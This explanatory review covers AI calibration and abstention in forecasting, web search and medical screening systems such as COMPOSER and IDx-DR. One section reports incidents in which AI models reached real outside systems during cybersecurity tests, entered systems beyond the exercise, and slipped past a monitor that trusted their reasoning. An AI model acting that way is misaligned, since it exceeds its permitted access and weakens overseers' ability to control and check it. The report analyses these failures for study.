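Sometimes the available evidence looks relevant to a question but can't settle it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment. On 40 market questions, the models committed 6.5% of the time with no data, 14.8% with two prices and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators.

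To test whether the panel's information mattered, Aggarwal replaced some or all of its numbers with figures from other dates, keeping them consistent with one another. This table shows the results for a separate set of 24 market events.

| Data shown | Commitment |
|---|---|
| A few real indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators fabricated | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number fabricated | 36.8% |

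The fabricated panels had almost the same effect as the real one, so the models were responding to the presence of a professional-looking display. Most of the effect came from three Claude models. Together, they committed 1.4% of the time when shown a few indicators and 40.3% of the time when shown a full panel, whether its numbers were all real or all fabricated.

The models also differed widely. On questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather with the most evidence shown, Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed, Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86% of the time, and two OpenAI models always did. But Haiku committed on 46% of the questions with a real panel in the fabrication experiment, so one test doesn't establish that a model is cautious. The models could read the panels, since they answered almost every question that the data could settle, nearly always correctly.

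Commitment is a loose measure of failure here, because a model that answered "50%" would count as committed. As discussed in the first section, a sound probability is a good answer when chance decides the outcome. If we count only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. With the panels, models gave forecasts much more often, but seldom confident ones. The forecasts were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

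A short instruction to decide first whether the answer was knowable cut the commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, without measurably worsening performance on answerable questions. An equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline, mostly using examples about things like dice and coins. The model then declined all 40 original market questions, but the training was unreliable when the required format left no room for written reasoning.

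### Do search tools help?

A model that can search doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. That should help most with rarely mentioned facts, including many about rare diseases. In *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), web search raised accuracy on 783 factual questions from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from 73.1% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Search made the models' stated confidence less reliable, though. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 17 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 8 to 21 for Sonnet. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but the figures are inconsistent, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it always claims to be certain.

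*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence, though from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. It compares the model's confidence with and without tools on questions the model got wrong in both conditions.

| Task and tools | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, no tools | 15.5% | 88% |
| Factual questions, trained to use search | 43.1% | 95% |
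| Competition mathematics, no tools | 12.2% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics, trained to run code | 18.2% | 87% |

In the search test, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so search did not make the model worse overall. But higher confidence makes the remaining errors harder to catch with a threshold. Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code makes a model less overconfident because it gives definite feedback, while search returns noisy material. Training that rewarded accurate confidence reduced this overconfidence, and the improvement carried over from a fixed collection of documents to live web search.

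An agent also has to know when to search. Kale asked 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of them and got none of the rest right. Their overall accuracy was only 61% to 71%, mostly because of badly worded queries and poor sources. When a separate program ran a Google search and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, they got 85% to 91% right. A hospital could therefore get more accurate answers by controlling how an agent searches than by letting the agent decide.

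The benefit of search also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped agents forecast economic and sporting events but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology. It cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

Overconfident agents can still give higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. In *BrowseConf* (2025), the best agent was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence on difficult web searches. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold could therefore remove many errors, provided the threshold was set using results from agents with the same tools.

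### A failure to stop in an unexpected situation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

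Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly explained away signs that its surroundings were real. When the company showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence in isolation, but while pursuing the task during the incident, it clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

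When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be real, but its actions barely changed. It abandoned its plan only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the real internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time the model should stop.

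Permission to quit helped a different model, an internal research system whose assigned target had gone offline. When Anthropic replayed the incident and told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, in every replay it quit within four turns of discovering the problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, then entered systems that were not part of the exercise.

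An outside monitor is an incomplete safeguard if it relies on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

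## What has happened where systems that can decline are used in medicine?

When a medical AI system declines a case, the patient still needs a diagnosis. Depending on the clinic, a nurse may take a better picture, a specialist may review the case, or the patient may get no extra attention because staff see only that no alarm went off.

### Unfamiliar patients in the emergency department

COMPOSER is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Every hour, it estimates a patient's risk from vital signs, blood tests and other records, unless the patient is too different from those it was trained on. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how it identifies such patients. COMPOSER compresses the patient's data into a short list of numbers and compares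 them with two stored sets of training examples, one with sepsis and one without. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, it labels the patient "indeterminate".

The method comes from conformal prediction, but here it tests whether the patient resembles earlier patients, not whether the prediction is right. The developers chose the stored examples partly by how much data each was missing, so the system may also label a patient with few test results indeterminate. More blood tests could resolve such a case.

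Across more than 6 million hourly predictions at two hospital systems, COMPOSER declined about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. In the median group of patients, it declined every relevant prediction for about 1% of patients with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues report 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than with comparison models, though the ability to decline was not the only difference between COMPOSER and those models.

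The system raises no alarm for either indeterminate or low-risk patients. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two groups differently. They suggest sorting indeterminate patients by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that staff know when to order more tests.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the departments began using COMPOSER to alert nurses. There were 5,065 patients in the 23 months before and 1,152 in the five months after. In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season, age, severity of illness and other factors estimated that the rate would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, which implies a reduction of 1.9 percentage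 points (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives.

More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen. A rise was plausible, because the alerts ran mostly through winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. The benefit is also plausible, because nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner.

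However, the study was not randomised and had no comparison group from the same months. Staff received training along with the alerts, and the training alone could have improved their care of sepsis patients. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The study also can't isolate the effect of abstention, because it compared care with COMPOSER to care without it, not to care with a version that always answers. Abstention may have helped by keeping false alarms down. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses left about 6% of alerts unacknowledged. But the main results don't report indeterminate patients separately, so they don't show whether those patients were treated later than others.

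*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a newer version of COMPOSER that adds a language model. When the risk score falls in a range where few alerts are correct, the language model evaluates 19 possible conditions, including several that resemble sepsis. This helps with uncertain scores, which are a different problem from unfamiliar patients.

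### When the picture isn't good enough

In eye screening, a common reason to decline is a poor photograph, and the simplest remedy is to take another. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Before the system makes a diagnosis, a separate algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and area covered in four photographs, and the operator learns within seconds whether they are good enough. If repeated attempts fail, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils.

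Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. About 35% of participants needed at least one retry, and 24% needed drops to dilate their pupils. Of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis from experts, only 33 (4%) had a final result of "insufficient image quality", so most of the initial problems were solved on site.

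Ten of those 33 people had the disease, as did 198 of the 819 who got an answer, for a total of 208. IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198. If a clinic refers everyone with poor images, 183 of the 208 (88%) will reach a specialist. If it sends them home, only 173 (83%) will. IDx-DR's selective error is the same in both cases.

Partly because of this trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for use without a clinician also interpreting the images. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, this was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's claim that over 1,000 clinics have used the system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability, which gives it a reason to make the system decline doubtful images.

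Google's system for the same disease had more trouble in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

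Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it. Slow internet caused further delays.

The Thai and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the Thai one is a share of images and the American one is a share of patients after retries. The Thai clinics also had far less capacity for declined cases. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60% of them each year. If a fifth of those screened had to see a specialist because of a poor image, there would be 540,000 such visits a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

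During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside patients' records before deciding whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work without changing the model.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its work caught 85%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines patients with signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Specialists also reviewed every image as a precaution, so the study did not test a system that sends them only the cases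 it declines.

### How much work is left for people?

The time that declined cases take each day is

cases per day × share declined × minutes per review.

Suppose a clinic gets 200 scans a day, of which 20 are hard and take a doctor 6 minutes each, while the other 180 take 1.5 minutes each. Reading them all takes 390 minutes. If a program reads the 180 easier scans and declines the 20 hard ones, the doctor still has 120 minutes of work. The program handles 90% of the scans but saves only 69% of the doctor's reading time.

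If a new scanner made the program decline 30 of the easier scans as well, the reviews would take 165 minutes a day. A doctor with two hours a day for them would fall 45 minutes further behind every day, or 15 hours over 20 working days.

An estimate of the time saved can be far too high if it ignores these differences between cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that checks wildlife photographs for animals and defers the most doubtful 1% to people. They estimate that it cuts the reviewing work from 302 hours a month to 3. But the 302 hours allow about 10 seconds for each of 109,000 images, and they put the time for an easy image at 1 second. If the deferred 1% take 10 seconds each and the rest take 1 second, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The system would then save about 30 hours a month, or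 91% of the time, instead of 299 hours.

The same caution applies to CoDoC, a 2023 system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a mammogram and when to defer to radiologists. Google DeepMind (2023) compared it, on a large set of UK mammograms, with the UK practice of having two people read each mammogram and settling any disagreement between them. It reports that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

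If the 66% refers to the number of cases, the time saved is probably smaller. For example, if the remaining 34% took twice as long as the average case, they would account for 68% of the original reading time, so CoDoC would save only 32%. The results also come from old records, and Google DeepMind calls the medical settings hypothetical. The radiologists made their decisions while reading all the cases, without knowing that an AI would have deferred some of them.

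Later tests were closer to everyday practice. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 London screening sites, in which an AI processed new mammograms without affecting patients' care. The researchers adjusted its thresholds during the study to suit local conditions. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that Google's system caught a larger share of cancers in clinics than the first human reader, with a statistically equivalent rate of false alarms. These results are encouraging for the AI's accuracy, but they don't show how well radiologists would do if they saw only the cases it declined.

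A deferral system can also save very little work if it flags too many cases. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from an AI already helping to read chest X-rays, and aimed to send clinicians the cases in which they would probably disagree with it. Clinicians disagreed with the AI in only 6.5% of cases on average, but the system was expected to reduce their work by just 4.8%. The researchers concluded that it needed to flag fewer cases in which clinicians would have agreed with the AI.

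People should also review some of the cases the system did answer, because reviewing only the declined cases would not measure how often its answers are wrong. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20,258 eye screenings in England, in which software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. People assessed every case the software marked as positive and a random 10% of the negatives. Out of 1,000 negatives, they would check 100. If all 100 were correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among negatives would be about 3%.

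### Reviewers struggle with the same cases

Declined cases are harder than average because the system selects for difficulty, and what makes a case hard for an AI often makes it hard for a person too. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, patients with cataracts needed more attempts to get a usable photograph, and a cloudy lens also makes it harder for a doctor to see the retina.

Bondi and colleagues measured this overlap with their wildlife photographs. The AI was right about 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right about only 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of images in general. But 198 people recruited online, who were shown 80 deferred images without any information from the AI, got only 58.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

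The AI had been wrong about half of these 80 images. People who did not see its prediction got about 66% right where the AI was right and about 50%, no better than chance, where it was wrong. The participants were not experts, and doctors may do better on medical images. But a hospital that estimates its specialists' accuracy from all their cases will overestimate how well they do on the deferred ones, and its program will defer too often.

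With rare diseases, the reviewer may also lack experience. If a hospital has seen 12 cases of a rare tumour in ten years, split among six doctors, each has seen two on average. A doctor can still order a biopsy, look up the patient's history or ask a colleague elsewhere, so deferral is more useful when it leads to new evidence than when the doctor looks at the same image again.

Reading only declined cases could also change a doctor's skills. The doctor would see rare diseases more often but have fewer ordinary cases to compare them with, and would learn little without finding out the final diagnosis.

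### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also tested whether a message from the AI affects people's accuracy. Each participant saw 20 of the 80 deferred images under each of four conditions. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
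| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The notice alone worked best. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred from it that the image was difficult and so concentrated harder, but did not test this explanation.

Compared with no message, showing people the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when it was wrong. People were more likely to follow the AI when they were unsure, and even before seeing its prediction they were more likely to agree with it when it was right, so its wrong predictions had more room to change their answers.

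This suggests telling a reviewer that the AI has declined a case but hiding its best guess, at least until the reviewer has formed an opinion. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when told that the AI had declined, but the combined effect of the different messages was not the same for them.

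### AI advice makes people less willing to abstain

A doctor who receives a declined case may also need to say "I don't know" and order more tests. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely say this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

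The table shows the share of questions they declined. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so L = 1.

| Experiment | No money, no AI | No money, with AI | Money, no AI | Money, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Repeat with recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Second, also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
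| Third, repeated reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fourth, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised the share of wrong ones from 55% to 89%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

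Having money at stake made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately when it was available, but they still declined far too rarely. In the third experiment, people could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but with money at stake, those who could consult the AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for those who couldn't.

The participants were members of the public answering film trivia for small sums, so doctors making serious decisions may be more careful. The advice was also deliberately wrong, and people might reasonably rely more on an AI that is usually right. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch an AI's confident mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that sometimes declined, so we don't know whether that would make people more willing to decline.
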